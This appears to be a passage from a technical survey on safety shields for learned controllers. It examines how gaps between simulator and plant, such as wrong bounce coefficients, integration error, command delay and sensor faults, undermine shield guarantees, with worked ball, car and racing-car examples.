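Their ball was 6 mm across and hit the plate at no more than about 1.4 m/s, so their numbers don't apply to the game, but the pattern raises a doubt about a fixed range of 0.85 to 0.97. Hits make the ball strike the ground faster. If the coefficient falls with speed, a lower limit measured by gently dropping the ball would be too high for a ball in play. Montaine and colleagues also found that the scatter at a given speed follows two exponential curves, one on each side of the peak. An exponential curve never reaches zero, so setting any lower limit partly means deciding which rare bounces to ignore.

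A measurement made under a wrong assumption can also look more certain than it is. *Listening to the coefficient of restitution and the gravitational acceleration* describes an experiment that derives gravitational acceleration from the sound of a bouncing ball. Assuming a constant coefficient of restitution would have given $935 \pm 10$ cm/s², but the true value is about 981 cm/s², so the error is more than four times the stated uncertainty.

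Including uncertainty in the model does help. Because the adversary may pick any outcome the model allows, a shield built from the exact successor relation would protect against every bounce from 0.85 to 0.97, however rare, but not against a bounce of 0.84. The guarantee about bounces therefore depends entirely on the lower end of the range, which doesn't come from first principles.

### Widening the range until no strategy is left

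If the designer does not know the exact value of a parameter, they can let the adversary choose it from a range. The controller must then stay safe for every value in that range.

This differs from treating the parameter as random. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, illustrate the difference with a drone flying in wind. An engineer can use weather data to estimate how likely a gust is. But an engineer who knows only that the drone's mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg has no basis for assigning probabilities to the values in that range. The paper therefore uses probabilities for the wind and worst-case reasoning for the mass.

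The method applies to systems with linear dynamics and uses a nominal model with a mass of 1 kg. For each cell of the grid, it computes a set containing all the errors that the other masses could cause in one step, and adds this set to the predicted next state. It also adds random samples of the wind's effect. For each sample, the method counts a cell as certainly reached only if the cell contains the whole enlarged set, and as possibly reached if the set touches the cell. These counts give a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability, and the controller maximizes its chance of success under the least favourable probabilities within the bounds.

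Badings and colleagues tested this on a drone that had to reach a target position without exceeding a speed limit, with almost no random noise. They compared the robust controller with one designed for a mass of exactly 1 kg. At the ends of the mass range, the 1 kg controller fell short of its guaranteed probability of success from 6% of the starting states. The robust controller met its guarantee from all of them, even for masses well outside the range. The tests were all in simulation, so they show that the method handles a wrong mass but don't test whether the drone model is otherwise right.

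For the ball, the same idea means lowering $b$ row by row in the table above. A shield for the range from 0.84 to 0.97 would be stricter than the published one, and a shield for 0.83 would be stricter still. When $b$ is below 0.828, no cells are winning, even for a player with perfect timing. With a decision only every 0.1 seconds, the winning cells disappear at a higher value of $b$, somewhere between 0.828 and 0.85.

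Rounding to cells uses up the same reserve. With $b = 0.85$, weakest hits and perfect timing, the ball gains at most about 0.5 m/s from one pass to the next. A pass takes eight or nine control periods. If rounding loses half a cell in height and half a cell in speed in each period, cells 0.02 wide remove roughly 0.3 m/s per pass, and cells twice as wide would remove the entire gain. This is only an estimate, but it is consistent with published results. Brorholt and colleagues report that a coarser grid can leave the ball with no safe cells at all. JuliaReach, the rigorous tool they used for comparison, found no safe strategy with cells 0.02 wide. It also failed with cells half that width until they made its time step smaller. A designer who wants to allow for a weaker bounce may therefore also need a finer grid.

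An empty result is useful because the designer learns from it that this player can't guarantee safety against that much uncertainty. Badings and colleagues list three options for this case: refine the grid, draw more samples, or narrow the range by learning more about the parameter. Only the last of these helps if the range is too wide. The designer could also change the plant, for example by giving the player a stronger hit.

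The worst case can be more severe than anything the real plant does. The enlarged sets of Badings and colleagues allow a different mass at every step, although a drone's mass stays constant in flight. This makes no difference for the ball if timing is perfect, since the worst an adversary can do is choose the lowest bounce every time. For other systems, letting the parameter vary may rule out strategies that would be safe for every constant value.

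Uncertain probabilities call for a slightly different game. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary choose the transition probabilities from a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. They look for a function $\beta$ that equals 1 in unsafe states and satisfies

$$\beta(s) \ge \inf_a \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}[\beta(s')]$$

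everywhere else. Then $\beta(s)$ is an upper bound on the risk from state $s$ if the agent plays well and the adversary does its worst. The shield gives the agent a budget of risk at the start and blocks choices that could overspend it. With a budget of zero, this amounts to the game used for the ball, in which no successor may be a losing one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the sets from observed transitions so that they contain the true probabilities with high confidence. In their experiments, shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities sometimes violated the safety requirement, while shields built from the sets met it. Their method accepts observations from earlier operation or from a simulator, but sets estimated from simulator runs don't account for differences between the simulator and the real plant.

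### Domain randomization makes a weaker promise

In robotics, a more popular way to deal with uncertain parameters is domain randomization. The learner trains in many copies of the simulator with different masses, frictions and so on, in the hope that the real system resembles one of them. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the original form samples parameters uniformly from broad ranges that look reasonable. A later variant fits the parameter distribution to data from the real system before training.

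The ranges may be the same as in a robust shield, but the learner optimizes an average over them. In the notation of As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, domain randomization solves

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\xi$ the random parameters, $J$ the reward, $C$ the safety cost and $d$ the permitted cost. A policy can satisfy this constraint while doing badly for some values of $\xi$, provided that it does well enough for the others.

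Suppose each training copy of the ball has its own constant $b$, drawn uniformly between 0.83 and 0.97. A player who skips one hit at 7 m/s and hits on every later pass loses the ball only if $b$ is below about 0.838, as it is in at most 6% of the copies. If the constraint allows failure in 10% of the copies, the learner may skip the hit. A worst-case shield for the same range would forbid it. If the real ball has $b = 0.83$, skipping the hit can lose the ball, even though it is safe in at least 94% of the copies.

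Real robots have shown the same weakness. In tests on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, policies trained with domain randomization satisfied the safety constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on both robots. The samples were small, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

A counterexample by As and colleagues shows that averaging is only part of the problem. An agent chooses once between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In every simulator, the first action leads there with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ and the second with probability $\frac{1}{2}$. The cost limit corresponds to a probability of exactly $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, so the agent picks the first action, which earns more reward and just meets the limit. In reality both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$,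 so the first action breaks the limit, while the second would have just met it. The failure occurs for any $\varepsilon$ up to a quarter, however small. A worst-case method that considered only these identical simulators would make the same mistake, because considering a range of models helps only if reality lies inside that range.

*SPiDR* remedies this by adding a penalty to the safety cost wherever the randomized simulators predict different next states, so the learner avoids situations in which the parameters matter a lot. With this penalty, both robots stayed within the permitted cost. *SPiDR* also proves that the policy is safe in the real environment if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the actual gap between simulator and reality. The proof concerns expected cost, so individual runs may still be unsafe.

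Disagreement between simulators is also an imperfect measure of their distance from reality. If the simulators are deterministic and all contain the same wrong parameter value, their predictions are identical and the penalty is zero. As and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the predictions always have some minimum spread and that reality is not too far from the randomized simulators as a group.

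*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists two kinds of proofs about domain randomization. Some bound the gap between simulation and reality for uniform ranges, and others show that the fitted variant is statistically consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the truth as the data grow. Neither kind guarantees that a trained policy is safe for every parameter in the range. Fitting may even make such safety harder to achieve, because a distribution concentrated on the most plausible values gives the learner less practice with unlikely ones. For the ball, those include the weak bounces that determine whether it survives.

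## How much error does the simulator's own numerics add?

A simulator with the right equations and parameters can still put the ball in the wrong place, because few simulators solve their equations exactly. Most integrate numerically. They calculate how fast each quantity is changing in the current state, move the state a short step in that direction, and repeat until the control period ends. The error depends on the method and the step length $h$.

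### Euler's method on a falling ball

The simplest method, explicit Euler, treats every rate of change as constant during a step. For the ball in flight, with $g = 9.81$, one step is

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + h v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - g h.$$

The velocity comes out right because gravity is constant. The height doesn't, because each step uses the velocity from the start of the step, and gravity has reduced it by the end. After $n$ steps, at time $t = nh$, the simulated height is

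$$p_n = p_0 + h\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(v_0 - kgh) = p_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}ght.$$

The first three terms are the true height, so the simulated ball is too high by $ght/2$. With a step of 0.01 seconds and a control period of 0.1 seconds, the error is 0.0049 m, about a quarter of a cell on the 0.02 grid and half a cell on the 0.01 grid.

The cell from the first example covers heights from 5.00 to 5.02 m and upward velocities from 2.08 to 2.10 m/s. Without a hit, it has five true successors, two of them in the row from 5.14 to 5.16 m. In the Euler simulation, no ball from this cell ends below 5.163 m, so the table omits both of those successors, however many points the designer samples. It also includes a false successor higher up. The omitted cells have the least energy, so the error is optimistic for this ball.

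The game chains these transitions together, so the energy error accumulates. Whether the ball is rising or falling, each Euler step in flight adds $g^2h^2/2$ joules per kilogram, which is about half a joule per kilogram per second at $h = 0.01$. If we repeat the hand calculation for the bounce parameter with this added energy, assuming perfect timing, exact bounces and no grid, the lowest safe speed at 4 m falls from 2.44 to about 2.13 m/s. Entering 0.855 instead of 0.85 for the weakest bounce would have roughly the same effect.

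The sign of the error depends on whether the program updates the height or the velocity first. If it updates the velocity first and uses the new value to update the height (semi-implicit Euler, common in physics engines), the ball ends up too low by the same 0.0049 m and the shield becomes slightly too cautious. In either order, the error is proportional to $h$, so a step of 0.0001 seconds would reduce it to a twentieth of a millimetre but require a hundred times as much computation.

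### Which integrators the published shields used

When UPPAAL's simulator first supported differential equations, it solved them using explicit Euler with a fixed step chosen by the user. *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (David, Du and colleagues, 2012) describes that version and includes a bouncing ball among its examples. According to the *Options Menu* page of UPPAAL's documentation, versions 4.1.3 to 4.1.26 use fixed-step Euler, except for 4.1.20. That version, the Stratego versions and 5.0.0 use an adaptive Runge-Kutta method.

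Runge-Kutta methods evaluate the rates of change at several points within a step and combine them, so the error shrinks much faster as the step gets shorter. Free fall is too easy a test for them because height is a quadratic function of time, and any Runge-Kutta method of second order or higher reproduces a quadratic exactly, apart from rounding.

The 2023 ball shields very probably contain no integration error. In the thesis behind the method, Brorholt considered simulating the ball in small time steps but rejected this as approximate and slow. The thesis simulator instead computes the flight from a formula, solves a quadratic equation for the moment of impact, reverses the velocity, and calls itself for the rest of the control period, so it can handle several bounces. Brorholt checked it by running it with control periods of different lengths, which all produced the same arcs. The 2023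 paper defines the ball by the same formulas, but it doesn't name an integrator for cruise control, the converter or the oil pump.

The instructions that Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues published with their code specify two Stratego builds of UPPAAL 4.1.20 for learning and statistical model checking. Both builds use adaptive Runge-Kutta, so the program that computed the ball's table and the program that tested it also differed in their numerics. UPPAAL COSHY uses the same integrator for both steps.

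### Why a tolerance is not a bound

An adaptive integrator chooses its own steps to meet an error tolerance, and it's tempting to read the tolerance as a bound on the one-step gap. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, explain how such integrators work. In each step of length $\delta t$, the integrator computes the next state twice, with a more accurate and a less accurate formula, and takes the difference as its estimate of the error:

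$$e = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \approx c\,\delta t^{\,p}.$$

Here $p$ is the order of the estimate and $c$ is an unknown constant. If $e$ is below the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the integrator accepts the step. Otherwise it retries with step length $\delta t\,(\varepsilon/e)^{1/p}$.

So the integrator compares two approximations, never either one with the true solution. If both miss the same thing, such as a brief force between the points where they evaluate the rates, they agree and the estimated error is zero. The test also covers only one step at a time, while errors from earlier steps can grow. UPPAAL has settings that bound the error in each step and the accumulated error per unit of time, but it describes both only as bounds the computed signal "should" satisfy.

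This is good enough for most engineering. Kurtz and Castro guarantee accuracy and convergence for their own integrator, where convergence means that the simulated motion approaches the true solution as the user tightens the tolerance. The transfer condition instead requires a set that is certain to contain the next state, at the tolerance the designer used, for every state in the cell.

### Events between steps

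Bounces are harder to simulate than free flight. Modelica University's *Bouncing Ball*, a tutorial for the modelling language Modelica, distinguishes time events, whose timing is known in advance, from state events, which depend on the trajectory. A bounce is a state event, so the simulator has to search for when it happens. An adaptive integrator's error estimate doesn't indicate that a bounce is coming. In free flight both formulas are exact, so the estimate is zero and the integrator lengthens its step just as the ball approaches the ground.

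A fixed-step simulator that checks for ground contact only at the end of each step detects a bounce when the ball is already below the ground. At 11 m/s and a step of 0.01 seconds, the ball can be 11 cm below it. If the simulator moves the ball back up to the ground before flipping its velocity, the ball keeps the speed it picked up underground and gains up to 0.8 joules per kilogram in one bounce. If the simulator flips the velocity and leaves the ball where it is, the ball loses up to 0.3 joules per kilogram instead. The first method makes the shield too permissive and the second makes it too cautious, although both implement the same equations.

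A simulator can also miss an event altogether. Minopoli and Frehse (2016), in *From Simulation Models to Hybrid Automata Using Urgency and Relaxation*, built a Simulink model of a DC-DC converter whose dynamics should change when the voltage reaches exactly 15. The voltage crossed 15 three times, and the simulator detected none of the crossings. They point out that a digital controller on real hardware might miss the crossing in the same way, though one could also call this a bug in the model, since Simulink has special blocks for detecting crossings.

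Their remedy is to verify a relaxed model, in which the system may check its conditions up to $\Delta$ seconds apart and with a measurement error of up to $\epsilon$. If this model is safe, so is the model with any smaller $\Delta$ and $\epsilon$. In a safety game, the adversary would then choose how late a switch happens.

The same problem arose in UPPAAL. If a clock is at 2 and the user wants to detect values between 3 and 5, a delay of 4 skips them, so the tool has to work out in advance when the condition could become true. David, Larsen and colleagues describe this fix in *Statistical Model Checking in Uppaal* and say that it did not yet cover all complex formulas. To handle conditions such as $x = 3$ when $x$ is a floating-point number, they rounded clocks that came close enough to a whole number. Numerical stability was still unsolved at the time. They conclude that statistical model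 checking can show bad states to be reachable "up to numerical errors".

Modelon's *Workshop 4.3* (2022), a Modelica training exercise, simulates a ball that bounces normally for about two and a half seconds and then falls through the table. This usually happens because the time between bounces shrinks until the solver can no longer resolve them separately. An ideal ball makes infinitely many bounces before it comes to rest, and Brorholt's model avoids the problem by stopping the ball once it is slow enough to count as dead.

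### Contact in physics engines

Unlike the ball, which has one contact point and a known formula for its flight, a robot hand has dozens of contacts and no such formula. Anyone building a sampled shield for it would probably use a physics engine as the simulator. Kurtz and Castro trace the methods in most of these engines to computer graphics and games, where speed mattered more than accuracy. The engines use fixed time steps, and if the steps are too long, objects sink into each other, pass through thin walls or rattle. The right step length depends on the sizes and stiffnesses of the objects, and a dropped spoon can suddenly require a much shorter step.

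MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics and reinforcement learning, softens contact to make its equations easier to solve. Objects can overlap, and the force pushing them apart grows with the overlap. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, gives the overlap of a contact at rest as the load times the contact's compliance, or softness, which the user chooses. It also quotes an older comparison, which found that engines run with time steps too large for stability "effectively simulate a different physics model" and can no longer simulate holding an object. None of the engine papers the survey covers states a default time step.

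Numerical errors can look like physical behavior. In *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026), a small sphere strikes a block at an angle. In MuJoCo, the block repeatedly sank into the ground and its kinetic energy rose sharply, while the paper's own simulator showed no such increase. A shield for a system that must not run out of energy, like the ball, would be too permissive if the simulator added spurious energy.

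In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) threw simple objects onto a surface in MuJoCo XLA, a version of the engine for graphics processors, at its default time step of 0.002 seconds. As they varied the initial velocity smoothly, the final position oscillated rapidly, which they attribute to the time steps. A sampled table relies on a few evenly spaced points to represent a whole cell, which works badly if the outcome oscillates between them. Adaptive steps removed the oscillation, and in a test with a bouncing cube they reduced the error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time.

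In MuJoCo, a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface, and Kurtz and Castro note that this gap doesn't vanish as the time step shrinks. The gap is part of the contact model, so it is a modeling error rather than an integration error.

*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that a policy can learn to exploit such artifacts. It recommends replaying a sample of successful runs with a smaller step, tighter tolerances or slightly different contact parameters, and discarding any behavior that no longer succeeds. A shield designer could do the same with a sample of table rows. For example, halving the Euler step for the falling ball would move every landing point by 2.5 mm, which reveals the error and equals the amount that remains. Halving the step would not reveal an error that doesn't depend on step size.

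### Violations between decisions

The shield's guarantee covers only the moments of decision, so a violation between two decisions can go undetected even if the simulator is accurate. Under the 2023 paper's definition of safety, a converter whose output rose to 15.6 volts and returned below 15.5 before the next decision would count as safe.

For the ball, checking only at decisions delays the detection of a dead ball but does not change the outcome, because nothing the player does in the meantime can save it. A ball that leaves the ground at 0.9 m/s climbs to 4 cm and lands after 0.18 seconds. It counts as dead within 1 cm of the ground, but it spends only about an eighth of its flight there, so most decisions would occur while it is higher. Once it leaves the ground at less than 0.44 m/s, it never rises above 1 cm again and counts as dead at every later decision.

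In UPPAAL COSHY, Brorholt and colleagues avoid even this delay with the ball's separate failure state. The ball never leaves that state, so the check at the next decision always finds the violation. The same method works for the converter or a robot arm if we add a variable that switches to "failed" at the first violation and never switches back. But the simulator can only record violations it detects, so it would still miss a collision if the arm passed through a thin obstacle within one integration step.

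### Enclosing the errors instead of estimating them

Sound reachability analysis avoids both sampling error and integration error. It starts from the whole cell instead of a few points and computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the model can reach.

Even Euler's method can serve as the basis. By Taylor's theorem, if the second derivative of a quantity never exceeds $M$ in size, one Euler step is wrong by at most $Mh^2/2$. The tool adds this margin to the set after every step. For the falling ball, $M = g$, and the margins over ten steps of 0.01 seconds add up to 0.0049 m. This is the same as the earlier error, but the table now includes the cells within that margin as possible successors. Brorholt and colleagues cite earlier work by Larsen and others that used a set-based Euler method to obtain safe strategies for continuous systems without jumps.

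JuliaReach, the rigorous tool they used for the ball, is also set-based and divides time into steps. They replaced the random bounces and hits with ranges and ran the tool for each cell and action. The results below are for the grid of 3.6 million cells, each 0.01 wide.

| Method | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No violation in a million runs |
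| Sampling | 16 points per dimension | 57 min | No violation in a million runs |
| JuliaReach | Time step 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
| JuliaReach | Time step 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

The rigorous method took about 130 times as long as sampling with four points. Each query took only about 20 milliseconds, but there were more than seven million of them. Brorholt and colleagues remark that the ball is a favorable case because its equations are linear between bounces. The method would be slower on nonlinear dynamics.

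In an ordinary simulator, a coarse time step can make the shield too permissive without warning. In a set-based tool, it makes the sets larger, so they touch more cells and the game forbids more actions. With a step of 0.002 seconds, no safe strategy remained from the start, which the designer learned only after a day of computing. According to Minopoli and Frehse, set-based methods are often this pessimistic because a set has to allow for errors in all directions, so the errors accumulate, whereas in an ordinary simulation they may cancel.

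The sampled shield and the JuliaReach shield largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly stricter. This agreement is better evidence for the sampled shield than the million test runs. If the sampling code follows the exact formulas, its table contains only true successors, while JuliaReach's table contains all the true successors and some extra. The shield from the exact game must therefore be between the two in strictness, and wherever they allow the same actions, sampling error and integration error have made no difference.

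However, both methods used the same equations and the same range of bounces, so "safe by construction" still applies only to the modelled ball. A real ball that sometimes keeps only 83% of its speed could be lost under either the 19-minute or the 41-hour shield.

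## What if the plant has dynamics or faults that the simulator leaves out?

Engineers can correct a wrong bounce coefficient or a coarse time step without changing which variables the simulator tracks. But a physical system usually has more variables than its model. Motors take time to build up force, commands arrive late, brakes lose grip as they heat up, and parts wear. A loose joint doesn't move its load until the motor has taken up the slack.

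Effects like these give the plant hidden state, meaning quantities that influence what happens next but don't appear on the grid. If $x$ denotes the grid variables and $h$ the hidden ones, the plant's next grid state after action $a$ is some $F(x, h, a)$, where $h$ depends on what happened earlier. The same $x$ and $a$ can therefore lead to different successors, so this error, unlike a wrong parameter, can't be corrected by substituting a single right value.

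The transfer condition still makes sense for such a plant, but it is much stricter. The table has to list the cell of $F(x, h, a)$ for every value of $h$ that can occur with $x$, and a simulator without $h$ shows none of this variation.

### A brake that responds one period late

Delay is the easiest case to work out by hand. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple car model with a control period of 0.5 seconds. In each period the car can brake, coast or accelerate, and braking or accelerating changes its speed by 1 m/s. Suppose the car must stop before a line and every command takes effect one period late.

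A simulator that leaves out the one-period command delay predicts that a car at 10 m/s needs 25 m to stop. The real car first carries out the command it received one period earlier, so its actual stopping distance depends on that command.

| Previous command | Speed when braking starts | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 9 m/s | 25 m |
| Coast | 10 m/s | 30 m |
| Accelerate | 11 m/s | 35.5 m |

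If the car is 36 m from the line at 10 m/s and its previous command was *accelerate*, the simulator predicts that one more period of acceleration would take it to 11 m/s with 30.75 m left. From there it could stop in 30.25 m, so the shield allows *accelerate*. The real car ends the period in exactly the predicted state, but the latest *accelerate* has not yet taken effect. The shield now allows only *brake*, but the car first carries out the pending *accelerate* and reaches 12 m/s with 25 m left. Even with full braking from then on, it crosses the line at 6.6 m/s.

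The simulator's first prediction was exact, and its second was wrong by 2 m/s. The one-step gap is zero whenever the controller repeats its last command, so a log of steady driving would not reveal the delay. Fitting a better brake strength would not help, because in the period after a *brake* command the real car may lose 1 m/s, keep its speed or gain 1 m/s, depending on the previous command.

Adding the waiting command to the state fixes this. At 36 m and 10 m/s with *accelerate* waiting, the enlarged game allows only *brake*, and the car stops half a metre short of the line. The larger state needs no new sensor, because the controller issued the command itself.

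Cano Córdoba and colleagues build shields of this kind for delayed observations. The game is much the same as for a slow actuator, because with a delay of $\delta$ periods the controller must choose its actions $\delta$ periods ahead. The shield must store the last $\delta$ actions, and with three actions to choose from, there are $3^\delta$ possible sequences for every state of the car. To keep the game small, their algorithm solves it for short delays first and discards the losing states, since these are also losing under longer delays. For a scenario with pedestrians, the computing time rose from 0.8 seconds without delay to 119 seconds with a delay of three periods.

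Shields that account for delay are also more cautious. In a gridworld where a robot collects treasures while avoiding a child, a three-period delay cut the average score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the number of interventions from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps. In a driving simulator, the shielded cars braked earlier as the delay grew, and they avoided collisions in every scenario.

These shields depend on a correct upper limit for the delay. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that a racing car's stability often depends on the rare worst delays rather than the average, and that simulators often leave out such delays by assuming fixed computing times.

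A sampled shield can account for some irregular timing. In a variant of the ball model, Brorholt and colleagues let the time between decisions vary randomly from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds and got a slightly different shield. A decision that comes after 0.13 seconds would fall outside that model.

### Variables that the user leaves off the grid

The synthesis method can create the same problem even when the simulator is perfect. Every extra grid variable multiplies the number of cells, so UPPAAL COSHY lets users omit variables from the grid. Each simulation run still needs a starting value for every omitted variable, and the tool always uses the value from the model's initial state.

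Brorholt and colleagues warn that carelessly omitting a variable can lead to an "unsound shield". Their rule of thumb allows omitting a variable that always has the same value when the controller acts, or one that only tracks performance. In the ball model, the clock that times the player's decisions meets the first condition because it always reads zero when the player acts. The counter that tracks the penalty for hits meets the second.

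Suppose an engineer adds a delay to the car model, so that each command waits one period before taking effect, but leaves the waiting command out of the state grid. Suppose also that the model starts with the car parked and *brake* as its last command. Every sample then begins with *brake* waiting. Whichever action the algorithm tries, the simulated car brakes for one period, and the run ends before the new command takes effect. All three actions get the same successors, so the shield allows *accelerate* in every cell from which braking could still stop the car.

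Statistical model checking would probably expose this mistake quickly, because the test runs use the full model and carry the waiting command from one period to the next. Other omissions are harder to catch. If the omitted variable is brake temperature, fixed at a cold starting value, the shield fails only in test runs that brake hard long enough to heat the brakes. If the model doesn't include temperature at all, no simulated test can reveal the problem.

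### Acting on an estimated state

Sensor errors can also make the shield look up the wrong cell. An obvious repair is to look up every cell that is compatible with the sensor reading. If $E$ is the set of those cells, the shield allows only the actions in

$$\bigcap_{C \in E} \nu(C).$$

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on the task of keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, using a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. A neural network classifies each camera image into one of 15 states, which combine five sideways positions with three headings. A statistical method called conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to turn the network's output into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

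Allowing only actions that were safe in every state in the set generally made failures less likely than using the network's single best guess. It also sometimes left the aircraft stuck with no allowed action, because the states in the set had no safe action in common. With sets designed to contain the true state 95% of the time, the aircraft completed its run more often than with the single-guess shield. At 99% and above, the sets were so large that the aircraft was very likely to get stuck.

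The chosen probability holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The shield changes that distribution, because it changes where the aircraft goes and which images it captures. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new examples with the shield in place and repeating the process, but they leave that, and the safety guarantee it might support, to future work.

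In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. These rates don't depend on how often the aircraft visits the state. Because the data are limited, they estimate each rate as an interval. The shield combines the intervals with the history of actions and readings to bound how likely each state is now.

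In their two-state example, state 1 starts with a probability between 40% and 60%. The sensor then gives a reading that occurs 70–90% of the time in state 1 and 20–40% of the time in state 2, which raises the probability of state 1 to between 54% and 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when the designer requires 50% certainty but not when they require 60%.

This guarantee holds if the true error rates lie inside the intervals, but new lighting or a dirty lens could push them outside. It also assumes the dynamics are known exactly, so it doesn't cover a brake that responds late. The rigorous version was too slow for the largest models that Scarbro and Mangal tried. A faster version samples possible beliefs instead of enclosing them all, so, much like sampled shields, it doesn't provide a proof.

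### Verified racing cars in a real hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) shows how an omitted sensor fault can affect controllers with a formal proof of safety. A neural network steered the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, directly and without a shield. A verification tool computed a set containing every state the modelled car could reach, to prove that the car would never come within 0.3 m of a wall.

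The car had to take a right-angle turn in a hallway at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of many rays. The controllers in the hardware tests used 21 rays. The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modeled one, but it contained reflective surfaces. The model did not include the false readings these surfaces cause, in which a ray is deflected and the scanner registers open space in that direction.

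Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 of these controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and tested each one in ten seven-second runs in each version of the hallway. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs (91%) ended without hitting a wall, compared with 76 of 120 (63%) in the unmodified hallway. Nearly all the extra crashes came from the DDPG controllers, whose safe runs fell from 54 of 60 to 22, while the TD3 controllers went from 55 to 54.

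They then randomly removed five rays around the turn in simulation and tested four of the controllers again.

| Controller | Verified in the model? | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway | Safe in simulation with five rays missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 24% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | Did not finish | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 51% |
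| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 75% |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 83% |

The first controller had a proof of safety but crashed in every run in the unmodified hallway. The proof was valid, but only for a car whose rays never go missing. Once the simulation included missing rays, its ranking of the four controllers was roughly correct. However, Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller to handle missing rays.

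Their own counts only weakly support their claim that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway. The seven controllers that were successfully verified were safe there in 64 of 70 runs. The other five, for which the tool ran out of time or crashed, were safe in 45 of 50, practically the same rate. In the unmodified hallway, the verified controllers were safe in 47 of 70 runs and the others in 29 of 50, but with so few controllers, the choice of training algorithm could easily explain that difference. The hardware test was also more lenient than the proof, because a car that passed 5 cm from a wall still counted as safe.

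Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to add the missing fault to the model. They trained neural networks on 115 of the real runs to predict which rays would disappear at each position and heading of the car. They had no separate test data, so they compared how often four controllers avoided crashing in simulation and in the real hallway. Three were safe in 80–90% of real runs and, depending on the size of the network, in 74–98% of simulated runs. The fourth had crashed in all ten real runs, but 27–32% of its simulated runs were safe. If its true safe rate were 29%, the chance of ten crashes in a row would be only about 3%, so the model was probably too optimistic about the most dangerous controller.

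They then verified one controller together with a second network that repairs damaged scans. This took 8,236 proofs of about three hours each, or nearly three years of computing time in total. The fault model in these proofs reproduced every ray correctly in 87% of the scans it was trained on. The proofs therefore cover the reflections that this model predicts, which differ slightly from the ones that occurred. Waite and colleagues left a test on the real car to future work.

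More recent research has mostly refined the proofs. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues bound the sensing error separately in each region of the track, because most of the error occurs near the corner. Their best bounds show, with 95% confidence, that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls. They derive the bounds from generated runs and treat the car's dynamics and parameters, taken from the 2019 study, as known. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also uses a simulated car, which moves one grid position at a time.

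### When a larger error bound is enough

A designer can deal with a known omission by inflating the simulated successors or by adding the missing variable to the state. Inflation is simpler, but, as with the drone's mass, it lets the adversary choose a new value of $h$ in every period.

The car from the earlier example might have a brake that responds immediately but builds up gradually, closing 63% of the difference between actual and commanded acceleration every 0.1 seconds. If the car switches from accelerating to braking at 10 m/s, it ends the first period about 0.4 m/s faster than the simulator predicts and needs 27 m to stop instead of 25 m. Inflating the successors to include this error accounts for the gradual braking. The real car incurs the error only once, but the adversary can apply it in every period, so the game requires about 43 m and the shield is usable but more cautious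 than necessary.

The same approach fails for the full one-period delay. The inflation would have to be 2 m/s, but braking removes only 1 m/s per period, so the adversary could make the car speed up every time the controller brakes, and no winning cells would remain. Inflation works only if the controller can still make progress against the worst hidden value in every period; otherwise, the game has to track the hidden variable.

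Inflation can usually handle slack in a joint, since the position error it causes is about as large as the slack. Temperature and wear change so slowly that they act like an unknown parameter, and a shield for the worst value is enough if it leaves any winning cells. If it doesn't, the designer can measure the temperature and add it to the grid. Adding a variable with ten levels to the ball's grid would multiply the number of cells by ten. With four sample points per dimension, each cell would also need four times as many simulations, so the total would rise from 29 million to about 1.2 billion.

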